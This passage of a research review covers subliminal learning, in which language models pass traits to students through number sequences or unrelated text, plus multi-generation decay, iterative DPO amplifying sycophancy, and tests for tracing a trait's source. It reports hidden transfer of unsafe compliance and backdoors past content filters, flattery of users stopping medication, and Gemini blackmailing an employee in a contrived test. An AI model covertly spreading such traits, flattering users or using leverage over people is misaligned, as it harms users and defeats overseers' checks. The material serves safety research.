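Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) introduced the effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a model to love owls, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and discarded every answer that wasn't a correctly formatted list. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student's preference for owls rose, although it had trained only on numbers. The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to the Nature Asia press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favorite animal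 or tree over 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for students of a teacher with no favorite.

Cloud and colleagues got similar results when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. A teacher that gave harmful answers also passed on that tendency, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They looked for leaked hints by reading examples themselves and by asking language models to classify the data, and neither method reliably found any. The better evidence against a leak is that the effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models, because a hint about owls that a reader could understand should affect any student.

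### Why unrelated data can move a student toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student start from the same parameters, a single, sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the loss the teacher trained on. This holds whatever the prompts are about.

The reason is visible in a simple version of the derivation by Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Let *a* be the gradient of the trait, the direction in parameter space that raises the trait fastest. Let *b* be the gradient of the model's output on an unrelated prompt. The teacher takes a small step of size ε along *a*, which changes its output on the unrelated prompt by ε(a·b), where a·b is the inner product of the two gradients. The student then trains to match that output with learning rate η, so it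 moves along *b* by ηε(a·b). To first order, its trait changes by

ηε(a·b) × (a·b) = ηε(a·b)²

A square can't be negative. If raising the trait lowered the teacher's output on the unrelated prompt, lowering that output raises the trait in the student.

Suppose a model has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, both starting at 0, and its owl preference is 2w₁ + w₂. With ε and η both 0.1, the teacher moves to (0.2, 0.1). The table shows what happens for different ways of computing the output on a number prompt (all invented):

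| Teacher's number output | Student's number output | Value the student must match | Student's step | Change in student's owl preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ + 2w₂ | w₁ + 2w₂ | 0.4 | (0.04, 0.08) | +0.16 |
| w₁ − 3w₂ | w₁ − 3w₂ | −0.1 | (−0.01, 0.03) | +0.01 |
| w₁ + 2w₂ | w₁ − 3w₂ | 0.4 | (0.04, −0.12) | −0.04 |

In the last row, the student computes its number output differently from the teacher, so the formula contains the product of two different inner products instead of a square. A shared starting model matters because this product can have either sign.

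The theorem covers only one training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee alignment over a whole training run, especially once the teacher has moved far from its starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, therefore measured the alignment throughout training in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The teacher learned the digits. The student trained only on images of random noise, where it learned to match three extra teacher outputs unrelated to the digits. The student still classified 55 percent of real digits correctly, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

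The two gradients were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but their inner product was positive on 78 percent of steps. This slight alignment was enough to transfer the trait. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that pointed along the trait gradient, accuracy fell to 10 percent, while the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before. In a similar digit experiment in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah varied how far apart the teacher and student started. The student's accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the similarity of the two models' internal representations.

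A student is much more likely to pick up a teacher's trait when both start from the same model, but a shared start isn't necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared small Pythia language models that differ in their random starting parameters, the order of their training data, or both. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students ended up favoring the teacher's animal more than any control did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the starting parameters and data order both differed, 19 percent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

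### What a language model picks up from the numbers

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations by roughly the same vector on every prompt. The student acquired almost none of the trait when the researchers removed this vector while the teacher wrote its number sequences, but it did acquire the trait when they added the vector to a teacher without such an instruction.

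Fine-tuning gave the student a similar vector, and undoing the student's shift along it removed over half of the trait. The vector also helped predict which traits would transfer. For example, adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make the original model favor those animals, and students did not acquire those preferences either. Tang and colleagues found the same association in Pythia, but could no longer detect it after accounting for the strength of each teacher's preference.

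The signal in the numbers can be simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's answers with a random draw at those frequencies. Students trained on these sequences kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. In OLMo, most of the signal evidently depends on the order of the numbers or on how they relate to the prompt.

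### Ten generations on numbers alone

All these experiments stop after one hop. In September 2026, Vo and colleagues extended the owl experiment to ten hops, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model. They fine-tuned three copies of it on 90 short examples that praised owls, and each of these teachers then answered 30,000 requests to continue a number sequence. A filter kept only answers made of digits, spaces and simple punctuation, so no later model was trained on text about owls. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on each teacher's remaining answers. Each student answered the same kind of request to produce training data for the next.

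To measure the trait, the researchers asked each model 20 new questions that called for choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. A human annotator judged 340 of the answers without knowing which model wrote them and agreed with the count every time. The base mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. The three lineages, named after their random seeds, gave these results:

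| | Seed 0 | Seed 2 | Seed 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's number answers that passed the filter | 66% | 97% | 87% |
| Owl mentions, teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Owl mentions, generation 1 | 53% | 58% | 55% |
| Owl mentions, generation 10 | 20% | 18% | 25% |

Across all the lineages combined, the rate fell from 100 percent to 55.6 percent after one hop and 21.1 percent after ten. The drop was larger in the first hop than in the other nine combined, but the first hop was also the only one where the training data changed, because the teacher learned from text about owls and every later model learned from numbers. The nine later hops are therefore a better guide to how a hidden trait fades once it is in a lineage.

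How the lineages were chosen affects what these rates mean. Vo and colleagues chose seed 0 in advance but picked the other two seeds because a high share of their answers passed the filter. Among the eight teachers they examined, all of which mentioned owls in every answer, that share ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent. Some teachers had answers rejected because they wrote about owls when asked for numbers. Six of the eight kept at least 61 percent of their answers, so the chosen teachers aren't unusual, but the two that kept less would probably have failed to pass on the trait at all.

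A further test supports this. The worst teacher left only 444 usable answers. When the researchers cut seed 0's data to 444 examples as well, its student's owl rate fell from 37 to 4 percent on an earlier set of questions, where the base model scored 2.5 percent. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) suggests that number sequences from a biased teacher favor the trait slightly on average but vary individually, so the student needs many of them before the average effect outweighs the noise. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) likewise models the student as recovering the teacher's vector from noisy observations. A developer could make up for a strict filter by generating more answers.

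### Building a probe for the trait

Counting owl mentions can miss a preference that is too weak to change the answer. Vo and colleagues therefore also measured activations on the same 20 questions. They first had each teacher and the base read 20 other prompts about choosing an animal, and recorded the activations at the last token of each. Subtracting the base's activations from a teacher's and averaging over the prompts gives that teacher's shift, a vector. To score a lineage, they added the shifts of the other two lineages' teachers and scaled the sum to length 1. If v is the resulting direction and h a model's activations on a question, the score is

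v · [h(model) − h(base)]

Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers and v were (0.6, 0.8). If the teacher has shifted by (4, 7), its score is 2.4 + 5.6 = 8. A student that has shifted by (2, 4) scores 4.4, or 55 percent of the teacher's score. A student that has shifted by (−4, 3) scores 0 because its shift, though larger than the first student's, is at right angles to v.

In the layer the researchers mainly used, students kept 71 to 80 percent of their teacher's probe score after one hop and 56 to 58 percent after ten. The average at generation ten was 57.5 percent, compared with 21.1 percent for owl mentions. The two measures use different scales, so the higher figure doesn't mean the probe found more of the trait. An answer mentions owls only if they outrank every other animal, so a moderate drop in the underlying preference can cause a large drop in mentions.

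The researchers also ran two control lineages. In one, the first teacher was an ordinary copy of the base model, and the scores stayed close to zero. The other started from the teacher with only 444 usable answers. That lineage didn't pass on the behavior, but its students still scored 15 to 18 percent of their teacher's value under the default system prompt. A low positive score is therefore weak evidence that a model will ever show the trait.

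### When the owl mentions stop

The default system prompt identifies the model as Qwen, and every student trained with it. When Vo and colleagues replaced it with an empty prompt, the generation-ten students stopped mentioning owls. The original teachers still mentioned owls in 75 to 87 percent of answers under the same conditions, so the question format didn't cause the change. The students' probe scores stayed positive on every question, at 26 to 29 percent of their teachers' values, while the scores of both control lineages were close to zero.

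To test whether the shift in a student's activations could produce the behavior, the researchers computed the difference between each generation-ten student's activations and the base's. They then added this vector to the base's activations as it generated answers, a technique called steering. With an empty system prompt, the steered base mentioned owls in 18.9 percent of answers. Vectors from the control lineages produced no mentions. The test produced the trait in the base, not in the students that didn't mention owls, and the added vector was almost as large as the activations themselves. The result shows that the students' shift is sufficient to cause owl mentions, but not that the students rely on it.

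Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on the system prompt. In one test, students trained with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50 percent of answers when tested with that prompt and 13 percent when tested with an empty one. The rate before training was 9 percent. Most of the learned change acted at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. An investigator should therefore test a suspect model with several system prompts, including any that its developers are likely to have used in training, because a trait could seem lost if the model is tested only with the wrong prompt.

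The probe is of limited help to that investigator because it requires the original teachers. Vo and colleagues also tried directions built from the base model alone. A direction that contrasted owl prompts with neutral ones was indistinguishable from noise by generation ten in two of the three lineages. One that contrasted owls with dolphins still gave positive scores, but so did a decoy that contrasted two sets of dolphin prompts. The steering test is more promising because it needs only the student and the base model. However, someone would still have to notice what the steered model talks about, and the researchers counted only mentions of owls.

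### How far the decay might continue

Ten generations aren't enough to show whether the trait eventually disappears. The simplest assumption is that each hop keeps the same share, as in the Bayesian model of learners that drift toward their prior. Going from 55.6 percent at generation one to 21.1 percent at generation ten takes a retention of 89.8 percent per hop:

0.556 × 0.898⁹ = 0.211

A power law, in which the rate depends on the generation number k, can pass through the same two points:

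0.556 × k^(−0.42)

Here each doubling of k lowers the remaining rate by about 25 percent, so each further hop lowers it by less than the one before. The table extends both curves, along with two fits by Vo and colleagues. One fit is a constant-retention curve with an added floor for owl mentions, and the other is a power law for the probe.

| Curve | Generation 10 | Generation 30 | Generation 100 |
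|---|---|---|---|
| Owl mentions, constant retention | 21% | 2% | 0.001% |
| Owl mentions, power law | 21% | 13% | 8% |
| Owl mentions, fit with a floor | 25% | 23% | 23% |
| Probe, power law | 57.5% | 51% | 45% |

The first two rows are only an illustration, because any curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points. Average retention was 86 percent per hop from generation one to five and 93 percent from five to ten. This implies about 30 percent owl mentions at generation five, which is closer to the power law's 28 percent than to the 36 percent from constant retention. But each generation's rate comes from only 180 answers to 20 questions, and Vo and colleagues consider the rates too noisy to favor any shape. Whether there is a floor is equally uncertain, although their fit was somewhat better with one.

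The power law for the probe has more support. Its exponent is 0.11, so the score falls by about 7 percent of its value each time the depth doubles. The researchers fitted it to generations one to seven and predicted 58.9, 58.2 and 57.5 percent for the next three. They measured 58.7, 58.3 and 57.5 percent.

One possible reason the fading slows is that the trait has several components, each of which keeps its own constant fraction at each hop. The fragile ones would disappear in the first few hops and leave the durable ones. The theorem can't confirm or rule this out, because it covers only the direction of a small step, not how much of the trait remains.

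Running the same three lineages to generation thirty would help a great deal in telling the three decay patterns apart. Among 180 answers at that generation, constant retention predicts about 4 owl mentions, the power law about 24, and the floor about 41.

### Does the effect depend on low-rank training?

Vo and colleagues trained each model with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on to some of them. The add-on's rank, which was 16, limits how many independent directions it can change.

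Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of low-rank training. In their tests, transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at intermediate ranks (8 for cats and 64 for owls) and fell again at high ranks. It disappeared when they trained every parameter, and there was no transfer for dolphins at any rank. Blank and colleagues also saw the trait transfer only with low-rank training, but they interpret this as part of the mechanism. They detected the teacher's vector in some students with every parameter trained, though more weakly and less consistently, and suggest that it was too weak to change behavior.

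Later work suggests that LoRA rank affects how strongly a trait transfers, but it doesn't support the claim that transfer happens only with LoRA. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate for all ranks and found that transfer peaked at middle ranks. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that this peak disappears when the learning rate is tuned separately for each rank. Transfer is then strongest at the lowest ranks and falls steadily as rank rises.

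Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning. They also used plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had found insufficient. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) studies a model that handles images as well as text. The gain in the log-probability of trait answers fell only slightly, from 3.87 at rank 8 to 3.42 at rank 256, and fully fine-tuned students still generated cats more often than the original model.

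So the effect can occur without LoRA, but restricting the training seems to make it stronger. The ten-generation figures are therefore weaker evidence about large developers' chains, where training often changes every parameter. Retention could be much lower there, and none of these studies tested a chain trained that way. The trait is also mild and well represented in the base model, and the failure with dolphins shows that even the same kind of trait with a different animal might not survive the first round of distillation.

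### Retention over one hop for a safety trait

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured a trait with more serious consequences, the willingness to answer harmful requests. They steered Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 teachers away from refusing, by different amounts, and collected their answers to 1,000 harmless prompts. Students of the same base model trained on these answers, and the researchers tested everyone on 100 harmful requests. They define the transfer ratio as

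(student's unsafe rate − control student's rate) ÷ (steered teacher's unsafe rate − unsteered teacher's rate)

The strongest Qwen teacher gave unsafe answers to 92 percent of the requests and its student to 60 percent. The unsteered teacher's rate was 4 percent and the control student's 6, so the ratio is 54 ÷ 88, or 0.61. The ratio depended heavily on the model and on the strength of the trait:

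| Steering strength | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 teacher, unsafe answers | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama-2 student, unsafe answers | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama-2 transfer ratio | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 teacher, unsafe answers | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 student, unsafe answers | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 transfer ratio | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

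Llama's students stayed safe until the teacher was almost completely compromised, after which the ratio was 0.25 to 0.32. The highest figure is less reliable because 19 percent of that teacher's outputs were incoherent. The researchers filtered the answers only for faults such as repetition, not for signs of the trait, so this experiment is less strict than the experiments with numbers.

These ratios suggest that multiplying one measured retention over a whole chain can mislead. If a Qwen student passes on the trait as a steered teacher with about the same unsafe rate does, the unsafe rate would fall from 92 percent in the strongest teacher to 60, then to about 25 and about 12. Applying the ratio of 0.61 at every hop would instead give about 28 percent after three hops. König and colleagues tested only one hop and leave open whether the effect would shrink or accumulate over several.

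### The form of distillation decides what passes

The kind of training signal also matters. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, October 2026) compared students trained on a teacher's sampled text with students trained on its full token probabilities. Some of the teachers had first trained on benchmark questions. The students' training data contained only number sequences or answers to unrelated questions.

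Knowledge associated with the benchmark passed through both kinds of signal. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the smallest Qwen student rose from 50.0 to 56.3 percent after training only on number sequences from a teacher that had trained on the benchmark, but fell to 47.4 percent when the teacher had not. The evidence is much weaker on GPQA, a harder science test, where using the benchmark-trained teacher gave an advantage of 1.5 points, or about three questions, and most of the results come from a single training run. Behavior that appears only under a special condition, such as a backdoor, passed mainly through full token probabilities and hardly at all through sampled text.

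Mansurov and colleagues suggest that a broad property changes the teacher's word choices in many places, whereas a conditional one leaves little trace in text written when the condition is absent. If this is right, a distillation step on ordinary text removes conditional traits almost completely but passes on broad ones, and the retention measured for owls is a poor predictor of how much of either kind remains.

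### Does a faded trait still point to its teacher?

The ten-generation study was about persistence, but one of its checks also bears on a trait's origin. Vo and colleagues scored models along their own teacher's direction and along the combined direction from the other two teachers. The own-teacher direction gave the higher score in 65 of 72 comparisons. If students had inherited only what all three teachers share, the combined direction should usually have scored higher, because averaging removes some of what is specific to each teacher. So some signal specific to one teacher may survive. However, the differences were only a few percent, and the researchers did not test whether they could identify the teacher of an unlabeled student.

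Related traits make attribution harder. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 favorite colors, animals or cities and measured how much each possible favorite gained in the student. In 75 percent of cases, some other favorite gained more than the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. A search for the word "emerald" would underestimate the transfer, and an investigator who noticed the preference for green could look for the wrong teacher. The gains across all 30 colors are more informative because they tend to cluster among colors similar to the teacher's favorite, but they identify a group of likely teachers more readily than a single one.

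## Measuring whether a visible trait holds, fades or grows

A preference hidden in number sequences fades over many hops, but training text that shows a trait openly gives a student much more to copy. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a trait grows when each model trains on its predecessor's answers. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. In most of their experiments the trait held steady or faded, but one kind of preference optimization reliably made it grow.

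### The loop and the score

The researchers fine-tuned a model on a few model-written examples of a trait and called the result the seed model. The seed model answered open-ended requests for advice, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on the answers. That copy then wrote the answers used to train the next fresh copy. Each cycle is one hop in a restart design.

The researchers tried seven traits: "bliss" (a mystical, effusive tone), "lucky" (superstitious optimism), hopelessness, sycophancy (flattering agreement), misanthropy, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia's stock. The misalignment examples contained reckless financial advice. For the Nvidia trait, they measured general caution because they thought the specific belief was too narrow to survive many cycles.

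GPT-4o-mini judged each model's answers to 12 questions per trait, giving one score from 1 to 100 for the trait and another for coherence. The researchers averaged the scores the judge might have written, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the judge gives 75 a probability of 0.4, 80 a probability of 0.3 and 70 a probability of 0.2, the result is 68 ÷ 0.9, or about 75.6.

A run counts as growth if the trait score in any cycle from the fourth onward is at least 15 points above the seed model's. The researchers chose 15 points to stay above the judge's noise. Because one high cycle is enough, a run of 20 cycles has 17 chances to qualify. A run whose seed model scores above 85 can never qualify.

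### When students copy answers

Under SFT with restart, traits mostly held or faded. The amount of data made a large difference. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the bliss score of Qwen3-4B stayed roughly level, and with enough seed examples the trait lasted for at least 20 cycles. With a few dozen answers per cycle, results were erratic. The lucky trait grew in a lineage that began with 24 seed examples and used 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it faded to almost nothing by the sixth cycle.

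Two extra examples of a trait should not weaken it, so the reversal probably reflects chance in the training runs. To check how repeatable growth was, Roe and colleagues took settings in which a trait had grown and ran them again with new random draws. In some reruns they kept the original seed model, and in others they retrained it as well. The table gives the number of reruns that grew:

| Trait | Same seed model | Retrained seed model |
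|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness, restart | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continual | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nvidia pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The seed models explain much of the difference. For hopelessness, the seed model scored just over 5 with 14 seed examples, over 40 with 16, and over 80 with 18. Because the threshold was so sharp, a retrained seed model often lacked the trait entirely and couldn't pass it on. These rates overstate how often traits grow in general, since the researchers reran only settings that had already produced growth. Still, two lineages with the same base model, seed examples and settings can end at opposite extremes, so an investigator can't safely infer one lineage's history from another's.

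In another set of experiments, the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate model-written web pages that later models train on. Traits grew in 12 of 270 trials: five for bliss, five for Nvidia pessimism and two for misalignment. In Qwen3-32B, the trait grew with 30 documents per cycle but held or faded with 50. Growth was less fragile than under SFT, since in some cases the trait grew again after the researchers changed the batch size or learning rate.

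In both settings, growth usually came with a loss of coherence. The lucky model ended up writing almost nothing but clover and sparkle emojis, which the judge scored as almost perfectly lucky. A hopeless Llama model kept repeating "I'm sorry". A high trait score can therefore come from a collapsed model as well as a strong trait, so it is hard to interpret without the coherence score. Roe and colleagues see this loss of coherence as a natural safeguard, because a collapsed model is of little use. Sycophancy is a worrying partial exception, because the models in which it grew stayed fluent on the surface, though repetitive, while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

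### When each model trains on from the last

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference optimization, trains on pairs of answers and measures progress against a reference model. For each pair it increases

β × [log(π(preferred) ÷ π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) ÷ π_ref(rejected))]

where π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer and π_ref the probability that the reference gives it. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

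Roe and colleagues simulated users who always prefer the newest version of a model. The preferred answers came from the previous cycle's model and the rejected ones from the original model. Each model started from its predecessor's weights and used the predecessor as its reference. The penalty for change therefore measured only the distance from the predecessor, and nothing pulled the model back toward the original. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the same weakness in repeated DPO, where a bias in one round's model carries over into the next round's objective.

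Suppose the original model gives a lucky answer 10 percent of the time, and each round of training doubles the odds of one relative to the model it starts from. These invented numbers show how much the starting point matters:

| Round | Continual training | Restart from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 31% | 18% |
| 4 | 64% | 18% |
| 6 | 88% | 18% |
| 10 | 99% | 18% |

In the experiments, the lucky and bliss traits grew in Qwen3-4B under continual DPO across a wide range of settings, in some runs until they saturated. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. With a restart in every cycle, traits grew only when the learning rate was constant and the dataset was large, and even then they stopped growing after the second cycle.

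The trait compounds when training repeatedly pushes the model away from answers with less of the trait and carries the resulting weights into the next round. Continual training alone does not explain the growth, since continual training on documents produced none and continual SFT gave much the same mixed results for hopelessness as SFT with restart. Growth under DPO is also harder to notice because the judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high, even though sentences became much shorter.

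The first few models in these chains scored about the same as the original, but the trait later grew strong. It also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back instead of the original. Evidently, a difference too small for the judge to detect was enough to start this growth. A saturated trait may therefore originate in a model that a test for that trait would not flag.

*Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, describes restarting as the cleanest defense the researchers have evidence for, but probably an unrealistic one, because developers would lose the cumulative improvements from earlier rounds. The researchers say they used extreme seed examples and purely model-written data because they had seen no growth in more realistic setups. The experiments are better evidence of how growth can happen than of how often it happens in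 commercial models.

### Selection as a separate cause

In continual DPO the preferred answers were simply the newer ones. Real developers and users choose answers for their qualities, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such choices strengthen a behavior. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to score well on a reward model fitted to people's preferences. Let p be the share of the base model's answers that show the behavior. In the ideal case, training reweights every answer by an exponential function of its reward. If the average weight is m₁ for answers with the behavior and m₀ for those without it, then

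new odds = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (m₁ ÷ m₀)

The doubling in the table corresponds to a ratio of 2. If p is zero, no ratio can produce the behavior. A full explanation of a trait that grew this way must therefore identify both the source of the original tendency and the selection that multiplied it.

To measure the selection, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user states a false belief. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers earned a higher average reward. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

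Selection can happen more than once per generation. A company chooses which outputs to train on, then users share some of the new model's outputs, which find their way into later training data. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, analyze what is left if this continues forever. At each selection, the owner or the public picks one output from a pool, with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the selector's reward for that output. In a large pool, this changes an output's share from p(x) to

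p(x) × e^r(x) ÷ (average of e^r over the pool)

They assume that the rewards never change, that each new model exactly reproduces the distribution of the selected outputs, and that the original data shrinks to a negligible share of the dataset.

If the owner and the public have the same favorite outputs, the model eventually produces only those. If their favorites partly overlap, only the overlap survives. If they don't overlap, Falahati and colleagues conclude that the model ends up producing the owner's favorites and the public can only choose among them. Their main theorem is that whenever the two sets of favorites differ, no loop of this kind can simultaneously keep what only one side likes, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same outcome from every starting model.

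The conclusion that the owner wins is the least secure. If the public's choices fed back fully into the next round's pool, the two selections would multiply each output's share by e^(r_owner + r_public), and the output with the highest combined reward would win regardless of who chose first. A test with GPT-2 is inconclusive because the paper gives the owner's preferred length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. The public favored five to six words, and responses settled at around four, which could be a compromise or the owner's preference.

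Under the theory, outputs with equal rewards keep their original proportions. If both selectors favor lucky answers but reward mentions of clovers and stars equally, the ratio of clovers to stars should stay the same, apart from random drift in finite samples. Such ratios may identify the first model better than the strength of its optimism does.

Later work by Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, relaxes the assumptions by alternating at random between two rewards. When each reward gives little support to the outputs the other favors, both sets of outputs survive, in shares close to how often each reward applies. Suppose a developer rewards cheerful answers in 30 percent of selections and sober ones in the rest. Cheerful answers would end up at about 30 percent, whether the first model gave them 5 percent or 60 percent of the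 time.

People's preferences may also shift toward what a model shows them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, using an image generator whose output started at about 10 percent airplanes. When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, the share rose above 95 percent after 20 rounds of training only on selected output. When they initially preferred cats, the same generator shifted toward cats. When 90 percent of the training data came from a balanced set of real images, the classes stayed roughly even with either preference. An investigator could therefore infer the users' initial preference from the generators trained only on selected output, but not from those trained mostly on real images.

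The reward model can also be part of the lineage. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyzes loops in which developers retrain the reward model on outputs of the model it scores. Errors in the reward model shape those outputs, and feedback on the outputs can reinforce the errors.

Once a trait has grown, its level at the source is hard to infer from its level in the last model. If the odds of a trait double each round, a trait that starts at 5 percent reaches 98.2 percent after ten rounds, and one that starts at 50 percent reaches 99.9 percent. The tenfold difference at the source shrinks to less than two points, which a noisy judge would probably miss. To recover the starting level, an investigator needs earlier checkpoints or a record of how data was selected in each round.

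### How to report retention per hop

The 15-point rule uses no control lineage, so it can't separate an inherited trait from drift that would occur anyway. With controls that differ only in having a first teacher without the trait, the transfer ratio that König and colleagues used for one hop extends to a whole chain. If T is the average score of the trait lineages and C that of the controls, retention over hop k is

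(Tₖ − Cₖ) ÷ (Tₖ₋₁ − Cₖ₋₁)

Suppose an investigator runs ten lineages of each kind, and every average has a standard error of 2 points (all numbers invented):

| Generation | Trait lineages | Controls | Difference | Retention (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10 | 50 | |
| 1 | 52 | 12 | 40 | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) |
| 2 | 47 | 15 | 32 | 0.80 (0.62 to 0.98) |
| 3 | 45 | 19 | 26 | 0.81 (0.59 to 1.04) |

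The inherited part of the trait shrinks by about a fifth at every hop, while something else in the process raises the score in all the lineages. Without the controls, the trait would seem to level off, since the score falls only 4 percent, from 47 to 45.

Each difference has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. For a retention r, calculated from successive differences D₁ and D₂, the standard error is approximately

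r × √[(2.8 ÷ D₁)² + (2.8 ÷ D₂)²]

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. It widens as the trait fades, and by the third hop it includes 1, so the data from that hop alone don't establish a loss. All three hops together keep 0.52 of the difference (interval 0.40 to 0.64), an average of 0.80 per hop (0.73 to 0.86).

This formula treats the averages as independent, but a lineage that scores high in one generation will often score high in the next. When the full data are available, it is better to resample whole lineages at random many times and recalculate retention each time. The resampling has to use whole lineages because asking one model more questions reduces only the error in measuring that model. Investigators should also state whether the lineages share a seed model, since the hopelessness reruns gave opposite results depending on that choice.

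Retention above 1 means the trait grew, but near the top of the scale a value close to 1 may only mean that the score has no room to rise. The underlying scores therefore belong in the report alongside the ratios, with coherence scores for each generation. The ratio is better left out once the difference from the controls is close to zero, because dividing by a difference of 2 points with an error of 3 can give almost any answer.

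## Testing a suspected source by replacing its answers and retraining

To test whether a particular teacher is the source of a trait, an investigator can replace its answers with another model's, retrain the student and measure the trait again. The date-confusion result described earlier comes from a version of this test called post-training diffing, which the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published in 2026. The method compares two training pipelines, only one of which produces a final model with the trait, and swaps their components to find out which component causes it.

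The team studied three "hereditary traits" that Gemini models show after SFT and other models do not. It tested date confusion with 800 requests to summarize documents dated 2026. It tested blackmail in a contrived scenario where the model handles a company's email and finds evidence of an employee's affair, which it can use as leverage. For negative emotion, it scored how distressed the model sounds, from 0 to 10, when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.

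The team looked for causes in the SFT data because of its earlier work. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only SFT after pretraining. The SFT-only versions scored about the same as the released models on tests of safety and alignment, so the later reinforcement learning had apparently changed little. The team does not extend this finding to other companies' models.

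The team found that deleting the SFT examples that show such a trait is often a poor way to remove it, and designed the swaps to find out why.

### The order of the swaps

The original pipeline was that of Gemini 3 Flash, and the alternative was Olmo 3's. They differ in the base model, the prompts and the answers. Every run in the table starts from Gemini's base model and uses Olmo's prompts, so only the answers change from row to row:

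| Answers | If the trait remains | If the trait disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo's | Pretraining produces it, or neither pipeline's data settles the behavior and each base model falls back on its own habits | Pretraining alone does not produce it |
| A Gemini model's | Gemini's own SFT prompts are not needed to produce it | Unclear, because the prompts may matter or the new answers may differ from those in Gemini's real SFT data |
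| Some of each | The remaining Gemini answers are enough | The replaced answers mattered |

If the trait disappears after training on Olmo's answers but remains after training on Gemini's, the answers must be the cause, because the two runs are otherwise identical. One sentence in Google DeepMind's post states this condition backwards, but the next sentence and the results make the intended meaning clear. The third kind of run narrows down which answers matter.

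The team did not try the remaining combination, which pairs Gemini's own SFT prompts with another model's answers. That run would be the most useful one for tracing a trait that depends on the prompts.

### Which traits followed the teacher

The team drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model on four sets of answers to them. One set was Olmo's original answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, each wrote one of the other three.

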